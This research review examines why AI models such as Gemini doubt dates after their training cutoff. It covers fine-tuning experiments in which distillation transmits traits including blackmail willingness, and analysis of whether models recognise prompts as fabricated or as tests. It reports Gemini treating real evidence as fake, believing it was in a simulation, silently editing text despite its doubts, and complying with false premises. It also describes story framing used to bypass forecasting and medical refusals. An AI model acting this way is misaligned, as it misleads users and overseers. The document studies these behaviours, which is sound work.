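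*SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compares the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning on Gemini's usual examples. The tests covered moral dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, cheating on a programming task and 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The two sets of models had "remarkably similar" scores, so reinforcement learning seems to add little to these traits.

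Google DeepMind warns against extending this result to other model families. One reader's explanation was that Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak. Another asked how much of the behaviour was already there after pre-training. The comparison can't show this because both sets of models had been through supervised fine-tuning.

### Changing only who wrote the answers

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers often train one model, the *student*, on example answers written by another, the *teacher*. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) investigates why a student often acquires a teacher's unwanted trait even when developers delete the examples that display it.

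Date confusion was one of three such traits, along with expressions of distress and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived scenario. The models that had only supervised fine-tuning showed date confusion, so it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning of the model itself. The score is the percentage of answers to the 800 summary requests in which a second language model judges that the first doubts, in its reasoning or its reply, that the year is 2026.

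For comparison, the team chose Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which didn't show date confusion after its own fine-tuning. This counts somewhat against an explanation based only on the statistics of text, because Olmo 3 came out in 2025 and can't have seen genuine records from 2026 either. But Olmo 3 and Gemini 3 Flash differ in their pre-training, their fine-tuning prompts and the answers to those prompts, and any of these differences might matter.

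The experiment therefore kept the base model and the prompts the same. The team drew 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo's fine-tuning data and trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on them with four different sets of answers. One set was Olmo's original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three.

The date confusion persisted in Gemini 3 Flash when it was trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it was trained on the other three sets of answers. The prompts were the same each time, so they can't explain the difference. If pre-training had made the confusion unavoidable, Gemini 3 Flash would have shown it with every teacher. This finding doesn't apply to all of Gemini's odd habits, since distress depended more on the prompts than on the teacher.

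Teachers with more date confusion produced students with more of it, but the students consistently scored lower than their teachers. If this held for every teacher, even Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 must have doubted the date occasionally. Some tendency to doubt later dates may therefore be common among assistants, with Gemini an extreme case.

The experiment also counts against *subliminal learning* as an explanation, in which a model picks up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. In an example from Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, a student model comes to prefer owls after training on number sequences written by a teacher model that prefers them. This happens only if the teacher and student share a base model, but the date confusion passed between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which started from different initial settings.

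A student may also learn from the answers that it is Gemini, and then behave the way web pages describe Gemini behaving. Complaints about Gemini's handling of dates were online by late 2025. Google DeepMind considers simple versions of this explanation unlikely, because a single trait of "Gemini-ness" should have produced similar patterns of date confusion, distress and blackmail, but the patterns differed.

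None of this explains where Gemini 3.1 Pro's disbelief came from. Google DeepMind says that once a teacher model has a trait, for instance from reinforcement learning, it is easier to pass on to later models. An early Gemini model might equally have acquired the disbelief in pre-training and passed it on through its answers, which were used to train later models. Statistical patterns in the pre-training text would then be the original cause, even though a later model trained on different answers doesn't show the disbelief.

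### The 734 prompts with dates in the answers

The team next mixed the Gemini answers with Olmo's original ones, choosing between them at random for each prompt. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, so a few especially potent examples were not enough to produce the full trait.

For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, the Gemini or Olmo answer mentioned a date. The team changed how it handled these prompts and left the rest unchanged.

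| The 734 prompts | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers | Olmo answers | Present |
| Olmo answers | Gemini answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini answers | Almost unchanged |

About 7% of the answers were enough to produce the trait, and replacing them was enough to remove it. Deleting them did almost nothing, which is odd if the student learns date confusion only by copying examples, because deletion also removes most of those examples.

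Google DeepMind suggests that related behaviour "leaks in" to fill the gap, but isn't sure how. The remaining answers may contain milder doubts that the filter missed. Or the student model may infer what sort of assistant would write these answers, then behave like that assistant even on subjects the examples don't cover. Marks and colleagues favour this second account of fine-tuning, which resembles how a predictor infers the kind of document from its opening.

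Some invented numbers show how such an inference could produce the results in the table. Suppose the student starts with even odds between a sceptical assistant and a trusting one. Gemini's 734 answers with dates favour the sceptical assistant by 1,000 to 1, and its other answers favour it by 10 to 1 because their general manner fits a sceptical assistant. Olmo's two sets of answers favour the trusting assistant by the same odds.

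With Gemini answers throughout, the odds favour the sceptic by 10,000 to 1. Deleting the 734 answers only removes evidence for the sceptic and leaves odds of 10 to 1 in its favour, a probability of 91%, so the student still doubts the date. Replacing them with Olmo's answers also adds evidence against the sceptic, which shifts the odds to 100 to 1 for the trusting assistant.

The same calculation fits the random mixtures badly. If the evidence builds up evenly, the probability of the sceptic should jump from 14% to 86% as Gemini's share of the answers goes from 40% to 60%, but Google DeepMind found a smooth rise. A student whose scepticism can vary by degrees fits this better than one choosing between two fixed characters. The team counts the smoothness as only mild evidence for an explanation based on the assistant's character, and says it still doesn't know which features of the answers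 transmit the trait.

The team tried the same replacements on other groups of prompts, including 2,327 for which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned that it might be in a simulation. That share is surprisingly large, so the model that sorted the answers may have applied the label too loosely. If doubt about the date were part of a general suspicion of being in a simulation, these answers should have had an unusually strong effect on that doubt. They affected it no more than the team expected from the size of the group. The same was true of 540 prompts with role-play in the answers, although those answers largely determined whether the student would commit blackmail. At least in this experiment, Gemini's trouble with dates seems to be a fairly specific habit rather than one result of a general readiness to treat its situation as pretend.

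### Attempts to repeat the result

Conmy (2026), in *open distillation of hereditary traits 1*, repeated parts of the study with openly available models but couldn't find any date confusion to study. He showed 64 documents dated 2026 to each of eight Gemma and Gemini 2.5 models. The models treated 2023 or 2024 as the current year, which put the documents in the future, but a judge found no doubt about the date in any answer.

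This looks like good evidence that being shown text from after the cutoff isn't enough to make a model voice disbelief. However, Conmy also tested three newer Gemini Flash models, and they too scored 0 out of 64. One was Gemini 3 Flash, and Google DeepMind had found the trait in a version of that model. If Gemini 3 Flash had doubted even 5% of Conmy's documents, the chance of a zero score would have been about 4%. So either the rate was very low or his documents were less likely to provoke doubt than Google DeepMind's. He set the trait aside because he couldn't tell whether it was absent or his test was too weak. The quick comparison by a reader of Google DeepMind's post did find some doubt in Gemma models, so the choice of documents may matter a lot.

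Conmy repeated the comparison between deleting and replacing answers, with blackmail as the test behavior. He trained Nemotron 3 Super, a chat model from Nvidia, on answers from Google's Gemma 4. Before this training, Nemotron committed blackmail in 4.7% of trials.

| Training answers | Trials with blackmail |
|---|---|
| All of Gemma 4's answers | 25.8% |
| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B instead | 8.7% |

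The role-play prompts made up only 4.2% of the data. The contrast therefore isn't unique to Google's training process, though this evidence is about a different trait.

In another of Conmy's experiments, training a small Llama base model on Qwen3.5-9B's answers taught it to deny facts that the Chinese government censors. The share of these facts it denied rose from about 1% to about 35%, even though Conmy had removed the only 4 of the 20,000 training prompts that a classifier flagged as sensitive. He then added 660 prompts about China to the training data. The Llama model denied 48% of the facts when Qwen answered the added prompts and about 5% when a more honest model answered them.

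If date confusion works similarly, a developer could remove most of it by training the model on several hundred answers that treat recent dates as ordinary. That would take much less work than dating every text in pre-training, which is the remedy proposed under the third view. But it would mainly help people who use assistants, and a student that stops expressing doubt may still treat the date as unreal in ways that the judge doesn't count.

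### What base models learn about the present

A model whose output questions whether it is 2026 presumably defaults to another year. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year a model states and the year its verb tenses imply come from different stages of training.

On ten prompts that lead a model to name the current year, OLMo2-1B gave an average answer of 2011 after pre-training. Its answers varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it assigned an average probability of only 6.1% to the year it named. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 2023 every time it gave a year, with an average probability of 60%. The larger OLMo2-7B changed in much the same way.

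Part of this change may come from the wording of the prompts. The fine-tuned models received instructions, whereas the base models received text to complete, such as an opening that introduces a story about the current year and stops after "The year is". A story can be set in any year, so a base model that spreads its guesses across many years may be predicting quite well.

The researchers also fine-tuned OLMo2-1B after removing every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which removed all the years. The model then consistently answered 2021, but with an average probability of only 19%. Learning to follow instructions was apparently enough to make the model settle on one year, and the years in the unfiltered examples determined which year it chose and raised its probability.

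The year implied by verb tenses formed during pre-training and persisted through fine-tuning. In OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the internal activations that links a year to its tense. Swapping this signal between two sentences with different years changed the predicted tense accordingly. They found no comparable mechanism shared by different ways of asking for the current year.

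These results fit Google DeepMind's finding that the example answers largely determine whether Gemini objects to a date. An assistant's explicit opinion about the year is learned late and is easy to change. But the results also suggest that pre-training has effects that training on such answers may not change. A Gemini 3 Flash model trained on Olmo's answers might summarise a document from 2026 without complaint and still write about that year in the future tense. Google DeepMind didn't measure which tenses its student models used, though tense may matter more than a stated opinion when a model continues a page dated 2050.

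### How far the result reaches

All of Google DeepMind's students started from one base model, Gemini 3 Flash. Another base model might have a stronger tendency to doubt later dates, which training on Olmo's answers wouldn't remove. Newer Gemini models may also behave differently. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists the two studies under a programme that works with Gemini's developers to get its results into production.

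The line between pre-training and fine-tuning is also less clear than it appears in the experiment. Conmy notes that Qwen3.5-9B's published base model is unusually likely to identify itself as Qwen, probably because its developers included some assistant-like text late in pre-training. The base model also showed some of the censorship before he fine-tuned it. A base model trained on such text could learn from other assistants' answers to question dates, and researchers testing it would wrongly attribute the habit to ordinary web pages.

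The task is a larger problem, because a model can summarise a forecast, a short story or a genuine report in much the same way without identifying which it has been given. The score also counts only doubts that a fine-tuned model states in its output, so it doesn't measure how a base model would continue a page from 2026.

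## Does added detail make an unlikely document more credible or more suspicious?

Someone who can't change a model's training can still change the prompt, and the usual advice is to add detail. This advice assumes that each added detail is more common in genuine pages than in other pages. But some details are more common in prompts, and adding those makes a page look less genuine. Hubinger and colleagues recommend adding observations, but note that if an observation is unlikely enough, a model may conclude that somebody wrote it to extract a prediction, because that explains the observation better than the event having happened.

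A few impressive details can make a page more likely to be an imitation than genuine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10,000 genuine announcements of research results for every prompt that imitates one. Suppose also that 1% of genuine announcements report the solution of a famous problem, compared with 20% of the prompts, because people who write prompts tend to ask for something impressive. This detail lowers the odds that the page is genuine from 10,000:1 to 500:1. Three more details with the same effect, such as unanimous praise from reviewers, lower them to 25:1, then 1.25:1, then 1:16.

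A dull detail can instead make a document more credible. A reader's complaint about a broken link might appear on one genuine page in ten but only one prompt in a hundred, because few people would bother to invent it. Including the complaint would then improve the odds that the document is genuine from 1:16 to about 1:1.6. Such complaints would stop helping once prompt writers learned to include them.

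The explanations available to a model also depend on what exists in the world. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game, which in 1990 was most likely played by exceptional humans but by 2022 had almost certainly come from a machine. They raise this because they worry about models imitating dangerous AI systems. The same reasoning applies to prompts, which have become much more common on the web since people began publishing their exchanges with chatbots.

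### Facts that are easy to check and hard to forge

Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a user can disguise a prompt from a powerful model, because some facts are much easier to check than to produce. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is easier than finding the two factors of 8,633. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers, whose two prime factors nobody has announced. A page from 2050 might include those factors, and a model could check them by multiplying. A user faking such a page today can't supply them, and an invented pair would fail the check.

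The RSA-2048 example may not last. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher factored a 270-digit number in September with the help of Claude and idle processors, though RSA-2048 was still out of reach for conventional computers. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If somebody factors RSA-2048, the argument will need a different example, but any fact that is easier to check than to produce will do.

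Leaving out a fact that no forger could supply often does little harm to a page's credibility. If a share *f* of genuine pages contain such a fact, its absence multiplies the odds that a page is genuine by 1 − *f*. Hardly any forum posts quote the factors of RSA-2048, so for those *f* is close to zero. For a post that announces a new proof, *f* might be 0.99, because nearly every genuine author would include the proof, and leaving it out would then lower the odds a hundredfold. This is a problem for users who want research from the future, because research posts are full of results that a reader can check. Including a false factorisation lowers the odds more than leaving the factors out, because a genuine page would contain a false one only by mistake.

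### Disguising a prompt, or making the disguise unnecessary

One remedy might be to have a second model read candidate prompts and discard the ones it recognises as prompts. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this model would have to be as good at recognising them as the model that receives the remaining prompts. Otherwise, the filter keeps pages with flaws that only the stronger model can see. Filtering also can't add information that the forged pages lack, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

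Leaving out whatever is impossible to forge could create a gap that gives the prompt away. It would also be hard to be confident that nothing unforgeable remained, according to Hubinger and colleagues. The user would need to know every feature that a more capable model could check.

A longer text also has more chances to contradict itself, just as a longer video has more chances to break the laws of physics and be taken for animation. If each detail has an independent 99% chance of fitting with the rest, a user has a 37% chance of writing 100 details without an inconsistency and less than a 1% chance of writing 500.

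Hubinger and colleagues think a good enough AI system might be able to generate observations without such slips. But the predictor might identify the observations as that system's output, and then predict what the system would generate next instead of what would be observed in the world.

Their alternative is to condition on a classifier's output. The user conditions on a classifier having reported that a picture contains a dog, and the predictor generates the picture. The user supplies no picture that could contain a mistake. They raise no objection to this method, but one seems to follow from their view that users can condition only on observations. Classifiers make errors, so the most likely cause of the output "genuine post from 2050" may be a good story that the classifier misclassified. The method could also take a lot of computation. One way to carry it out is to generate many texts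 and keep those the classifier accepts. If it accepts one in 10,000, each accepted text takes 10,000 attempts on average.

Hubinger and colleagues expect disguises to fail, so they put more hope in a model that recognises a prompt as fictional and still answers as if it were true. They are "quite uncertain" whether training would teach a model to do this or to write whatever the user might type next. Building the condition into the model by fine-tuning wouldn't avoid the problem, because the user would still have to ask a question, and the model might continue the question instead of answering it.

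Even a model that predicts only what developers will scrape from the internet, and not what people type into chatbots, can mistake a strange page for a prompt. The internet contains collections of prompts, and the page may be more likely to appear in one of these than anywhere else. Hubinger and colleagues suggest either adding evidence that the page comes from somewhere else or removing prompts from the training data.

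### A cell phone in a Victorian story

In some informal examples, one detail changed how GPT-3 interpreted a text. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI alignment startup Conjecture, used the model to write stories. In some, the characters gradually realised that some kind of fiction engine was writing them. According to *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, this happened most often after GPT-3 made a mistake, such as having a character in a Victorian story take out her cell phone.

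The model then had to continue a story that very few authors would write as an ordinary historical novel. The phone made more sense in a dream sequence or a story about a simulation, so the characters started discussing the inconsistencies in their world and whether it was real. The period detail before the phone was not enough to keep the story Victorian.

The essay's most striking example is a chapter in which a professor seems to describe something like a language model. But Janus chose it from many branching continuations, and the essay quotes only the best parts, so it doesn't show how often the model writes such passages. The examples are also stories, and finding out that events are a dream is a common twist in stories. In a laboratory report, the same model might have treated an anachronism as a typing error.

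GPT-3 also sometimes got stuck repeating a word or sentence, and then wrote that the passage was an example of text from a language model. According to the essay, this happened because GPT-3's training text included discussions of GPT-2, an earlier model, that quoted the same kind of repetition. Endless repetition was therefore good evidence that a page was about language models.

Hubinger and colleagues saw something similar in text with no obvious fault. They prompted text-davinci-002 with the heading "The future of AI", and it generated several bland paragraphs credited to "an AI writer". When they put "This article was written by" directly under the heading, the model completed the line with "Sophia", which may refer to the well-known robot of that name rather than a person. The paragraphs themselves may have led the model to predict a machine author. However, the researchers note that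 an author's credit late in an article may be more common when the author is an AI, and that fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to identify itself as one. They also got different outputs when they repeated the test later.

They also worry about the people a model imagines. If a company used a model to simulate interviews with Bill Gates and followed his advice, the simulated Gates might notice that his answers were being used to run a company and conclude that he was in a simulation. He could conclude this even if his world were entirely consistent, because the situation was so unlikely. To avoid this, they suggest using conditions that are plausible in the real world, which rules out many of the most ambitious prompts.

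### Going along with an impossible premise

A model may also show no suspicion. In a small test posted to an internet forum in 2026, a user gave Gemini three false premises in academic language. One was that an "Institute for Advanced Topology" had proved that a circle has four right-angled corners. The prompt told Gemini to avoid traditional geometry and to calculate the area of a circle of radius 5 with the formula for a square. Gemini answered 100, although the real area is about 78.5, and invented technical terms to justify its answer. It went along just as readily with the other two premises, a theory of fire without oxygen and a claim that heavy objects fall faster in a vacuum.

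In the same conversation, the user then asked whether a circle can have four right-angled corners and whether the institute exists. Gemini answered no to both. When asked whether its earlier answer was a correct description, something it had treated as true, or compliance with a counterfactual framework, Gemini chose compliance.

This test shows that a model can produce a fluent, detailed continuation even when it has the correct facts available, so a user who gets a convincing page from 2050 can't conclude that the model took the prompt for a genuine record. The test doesn't show that the academic detail persuaded Gemini, or even that it mattered, because the user didn't report trying the same premises without it and the prompt explicitly told the model not to use the correct theory. Gemini's later explanation is weak evidence because it had three options to choose from and had just labeled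 the premise false.

### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable events

A model's internal activations may reveal more than its cooperation does. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied how 11 models represent four kinds of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable, because that makes no sense in any world.

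The researchers paired sentences of two kinds, such as one about baking a cake in a freezer and one about baking it in a sigh. They recorded a model's activations at each sentence's full stop, subtracted one set from the other, and averaged the differences over many pairs. This average is a direction in activation space that separates the two kinds. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction.

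In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions classified sentences from other datasets at least as well as the probability the model gave each sentence, and sometimes much better. Results for the six smaller models were mixed. Sentence probability was especially misleading when an absurd sentence used related words. For example, a traveler could fund scientific research and a microscope couldn't, but "microscope" fits better with the other words in a sentence about research. The internal directions classified such pairs reliably. So the right technical vocabulary may make a prompt more fluent without making the model represent its events as possible.

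Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. The table gives some of their examples for the model Gemma-2-9B. Each prediction comes from a formula fitted to people's answers about other events.

| "Someone is about to ..." | People who called it possible | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
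| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

A language model gives nearly the same probability to a sentence about being awake for five hours as to one about being awake for five years, but its internal directions clearly separate the two. Those directions mark five years as impossible less strongly than people's judgments do.

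Models first distinguish inconceivable events from all others, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The same order holds as training progresses, as models get larger, and in deeper layers. Treating an unlikely document's contents as improbable but real depends on the last of these distinctions to emerge.

The directions also seem to influence what models write. When the researchers added the direction for impossible events to Gemma-2-2B's activations, its completions of "Someone fed the child with a" changed from the likes of "spoon" to the likes of "new song". They call this evidence preliminary, and the completions in some of their other examples hardly changed.

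These results cover only single sentences about everyday events, and the study didn't test dates. Its categories don't separate fiction from fact, because a novel can consist entirely of probable events and a genuine news report can describe a very improbable one. Nothing about a forum post in 2050 is impossible, and a model could represent every event in it as probable and still attribute the post to somebody imagining 2050.

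### Articles from "the future"

Added detail failed most clearly when Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 on November 17, 2025, a day before its release, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). The model denied that the year was 2025, so he gave it articles and images from that year. It responded that they were fakes he had made with generative AI. His own account appears in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*.

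More evidence gave Gemini more to object to. It listed the "dead giveaways" that real Wikipedia entries were machine-generated, and when he showed it Google Image Search results, it found signs of AI in tiny details of the thumbnails. Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he did, the model looked at the internet and accepted that he had been right. (He thought he might have had an early version with out-of-date instructions, so the released model may have been less stubborn.)

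If Karpathy was playing a trick, as Gemini supposed, he could supply a tenth article as easily as the first, like the forger in the earlier worked example. But he didn't choose the search results, so a trick by him couldn't easily explain them. This is probably why search succeeded where his articles had failed, although Gemini's developers may also have trained it to trust its search tool.

Other users found that search didn't settle the question. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes how the model's reasoning called her nonfiction a "purely fictional scenario", citing the date in its instructions as one reason. It also didn't believe that GPT-5 existed. It then edited the newsletter without mentioning any of this. According to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model often told her that it was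 at least 99% likely to be in a simulated environment. When it searched for evidence, it often became more convinced. Blair suspects that Google trained it too heavily on tests, so it expects everything to be a test.

The February 2026 examples from jefftk also involved search, and in one of them an added detail made Gemini more suspicious. The prompt gave the date as February 12, 2026, which should have helped Gemini accept news from that month, but its reasoning cited the date as further support for the idea that it was being tested. In another example, the reasoning treated snippets from a local news organisation and a military website as "red flags" because they were dated 2026 and mentioned an unexpected vice president. A reader wondered whether training Gemini to resist malicious instructions hidden in text had made it suspicious of surprising information in general.

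### Who controls the source

Evidence from outside a prompt helps only if the model believes that it comes from outside. Suppose that a search would confirm a genuine page 90% of the time and a false one only once in 1,000. Suppose also that, if the page is false, there is some chance *c* that its author controls the search results as well and makes them agree. The confirmation then multiplies the odds that the page is genuine by:

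0.9 / (c + (1 − c) × 0.001)

| Chance that a false page's author controls the search (c) | Effect on the odds that the page is genuine |
|---|---|
| 0 | × 900 |
| 1% | × 82 |
| 10% | × 9 |
| 99% | × 0.9 |

Even a 1% suspicion removes most of the search's value, and at 99% the confirmation counts slightly against the page. Blair's conversations resemble the 99% case, since Gemini thought its whole environment was probably a simulation. More searches can't help much there, because whoever built the simulation could have faked all the results. The model would have to start out less suspicious, which would have to come from training.

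When a model treats its tools' results as reliable, adding detail to a prompt is useful mainly because the model can look it up. An email about this week's election can name the winner and the margin, and a search can confirm both. The same details would be much less useful to a model that could not check them.

For a page dated 2050, no such source exists. A search in 2026 finds no trace of the page or the events it describes, just as it would if the user had made everything up. The nearest substitute is something the model can verify by itself, like the proofs in Jermyn's prompt about Alice. But even a correct proof of a new theorem would be poor evidence of the date, because a mathematician or AI system working today might have found it.

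## Does reading a prompt as fiction spoil the content?

If a model treats a page dated 2050 as fiction, the story it writes may still be informative, because novelists put real expectations into invented scenes. Someone writing in 2021 about a family watching the next Academy Awards could most easily make the scene believable by naming a likely winner. A model trained on the same film news might do the same, and its story would then contain a usable forecast.

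### Predicting the 2022 Academy Awards

Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, tested this idea in spring 2023 by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about events of 2022. The models' training data at that time ended in September 2021.

The direct prompt listed the nominees for an award and asked which was most likely to win. The story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony as the presenter reads out the same nominees and announces the winner. Two research assistants submitted each prompt 50 times to each model, which gave 100 answers per prompt. The table shows how often the answers named the real winner.

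| Award | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Actor | 17% | 80% | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actor | 1% | 2% | 25% | 100% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 34% | 73% | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | 0% | 0% | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 0% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

GPT-4's stories look remarkably accurate, but asking a model the same question a hundred times mostly measures its consistency. GPT-3.5's stories were also consistent when wrong, giving Best Supporting Actor to J. K. Simmons 83% of the time. As a test of forecasting, the experiment has five data points, one for each award. The prompts list the nominees alphabetically for every award except Best Supporting Actor, where the eventual winner, Troy Kotsur, comes first.

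The results might also have leaked into the training data. To check, Pham and Cunningham asked about things they thought nobody could have predicted from that data, such as winning lottery numbers and the finalists of a 2022 college basketball tournament. Neither model answered these correctly with either kind of prompt. This makes a large leak unlikely, though the training data could still have included a little news about the awards. GPT-4's poor result for Best Picture is perhaps better evidence against a leak, which would probably have included the main prize.

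### Changing who tells the story

The researchers also asked for monthly US inflation and unemployment figures from September 2021 into 2022. Both models declined every direct request and gave figures only in stories.

In one story, an unnamed economist lectures undergraduates about the Phillips curve, a supposed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. GPT-4's inflation figures were mostly wrong, and its hundred answers included the true figure in only four of the months. In another story, Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, looks back on the year in a speech in October 2022. GPT-4's unemployment figures closely followed the real decline, and the range of its answers included the official rate every month.

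Powell's inflation figures were less impressive. The middle 90% of GPT-4's answers for October 2021, only a month after the cutoff, ran from 2.5% to 6.25%, a range wide enough that it was likely to include the true figure. The answers were closer to consumers' expectations in a University of Michigan survey than to actual inflation. This is roughly what follows from Wentworth's argument about authors, because a model trained on what people wrote before the event learns what they expected.

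The speaker may matter because a central banker quoting official statistics has to get them right, while a lecturer can make up figures to illustrate a theory. A good predictor would write each speech accordingly. But the two prompts also differ in other ways. For instance, only the Powell prompt gives the date of the speech.

Adding a true detail made the forecasts worse. When the prompt mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the Western embargo on Russian oil and gas, Powell's inflation figures were generally lower and less accurate, although such an embargo would normally push prices up. GPT-4's unemployment figures also became less accurate. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) later found that adding recent news to forecasting questions sometimes helped models, but sometimes led them to rely on rumours or give too much weight to the latest events.

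### Whether the story only removed a refusal

The stories may have done better because the models often declined to answer when asked directly. Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had discouraged its models from making predictions, since its rules restrict uses such as tailored financial advice. They show a similar effect with a medical question. GPT-4 declined to say what a headache and blood in the urine might mean, and told the user to see a doctor. When asked to write the consultation as a scene from a Tennessee Williams play, it had the doctor mention a urinary infection, kidney stones and cancer.

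If the story helps only by preventing refusals, most of its advantage should disappear when the direct answers are limited to those that named a single nominee. The published figures allow this calculation in three cases.

| Model and award | Correct, all direct answers | Correct, direct answers naming one nominee | Correct, all stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Best Actor | 19% | 73% | 97% |
| GPT-4, Best Actress | 13% | 22% | 42% |
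| GPT-3.5, Best Actor | 17% | 100% | 80% |

Asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-4 gave no prediction 48 times and several names 26 times. Of the 26 answers that named one actor, 19 were right, so refusing and hedging account for most of the accuracy gap between its direct answers and its stories. GPT-3.5 named one actor only 17 times but was right every time, so its stories were *less* accurate than its direct picks. For Best Actress, GPT-4's stories still have a real advantage over its direct picks. Counting only single-name answers somewhat favors the direct prompt, because a model may name one person only when it is fairly sure.

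A repeat of the experiment in May 2024 also supports the refusal explanation. By then GPT-3.5's training data ran to January 2022, two months before the ceremony, so it was still forecasting. It named the right Best Actor every time with either prompt, and the right Best Actress in 52% of direct answers and 53% of stories. Pham and Cunningham conclude that stories consistently did better, but stories made almost no difference in these two cases.

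GPT-4's newer training data ran to December 2023 and included the results, so the exercise became a test of memory. Even so, GPT-4 named *Coda*, the actual Best Picture, in only 2% of its direct answers but in all of its stories. The direct prompt asked which film was "most likely to win", so GPT-4 may have answered as if the ceremony hadn't happened yet. Its fictional Powell also gave the correct unemployment rate in every trial, but never the correct inflation rate, perhaps because there are several official measures of inflation and the prompt didn't specify one.

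### A larger test with newer models

Later models answer most forecasting questions directly, which makes the comparison fairer. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events in the second half of 2024, after the models' training cutoffs. Each model received the same news summaries with both kinds of prompt.

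The story prompt asked for a film script set just after the outcome was due. In it, the forecasting experts Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened and give the probability their models had assigned to it. Lu scored this probability with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table gives four of the results on the main set of 334 questions.

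| Model | Direct prompt | Story prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |

Eleven of the 12 models did worse on these questions with the story, and ten did worse on the other 130. The loss of accuracy varied a lot. OpenAI's o3 kept a little under half of its advantage over always answering 50%, while DeepSeek-v3 did worse than always answering 50%. Still, most models' stories contained some real information about the future.

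The prompts differed in more than their use of fiction. The direct prompt included instructions to consider how often similar events happen and to work through the evidence step by step, whereas the script had to be under 150 words. The word limit would mainly hurt models that reason in the answer itself. But o3 reasons before it answers, and it also did much worse with the story, so the word limit probably isn't the whole explanation.

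Storytelling conventions may be part of the problem. Lu had to write into the prompt that the experts are never wrong, because otherwise the model sometimes had them sigh over a failed prediction. A failed prediction makes a better scene than a correct one, and a model that predicts scripts well should reflect this. Unlikely outcomes can then appear in the story more often than the model's own forecasts would imply.

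Other changes to the prompt don't seem to help much either. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many forecasting prompts and found that most brought negligible gains. The prompts included one that asks for reasons for and against each outcome and one that casts the model as an expert forecaster. Stories therefore seem to have worked in 2023 because of how OpenAI's models of the time handled direct questions. None of these studies covers the models of 2026.

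### News of a pandemic the model had never heard of

In the opposite case, a model treats a prompt as a genuine record but has no training data about the events. *Counterfactual Thinking* (Hamilton, 2023) includes an experiment of this kind by Hamilton and Andrew Piper, first published in 2022 as *The COVID That Wasn't*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model whose training text dates from 2017 and earlier, on 1,368 articles by the Canadian broadcaster CBC. They then gave it the headlines and short descriptions of 5,082 CBC articles about COVID-19 from the first months of 2020, and it wrote an article for each.

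The researchers compared the generated articles with the ones CBC had published. As a control, they did the same with about five thousand CBC articles from 2010 to 2019, and there the tone of the real and generated articles was nearly identical, with the model's slightly more positive. On the pandemic, the model's articles were more negative than CBC's, by 0.12 standard deviations when the prompt contained only the headline and description, and by 0.28 when it also included the US health authorities' description of COVID-19 at the time. Even with the larger difference, the two distributions overlap by about 89%.

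The framing differed more. The model wrote more about the disease itself, using words such as "flu", "strain" and "infected" much more than CBC did, while CBC wrote more about the response, with words such as "crisis", "isolation" and "cancelled". CBC also named more people and, especially in the early weeks, many more countries and other political places. Hamilton and Piper suggest that CBC's tone grew more positive because news media tend to support the authorities in a crisis, a pressure the model wasn't under.

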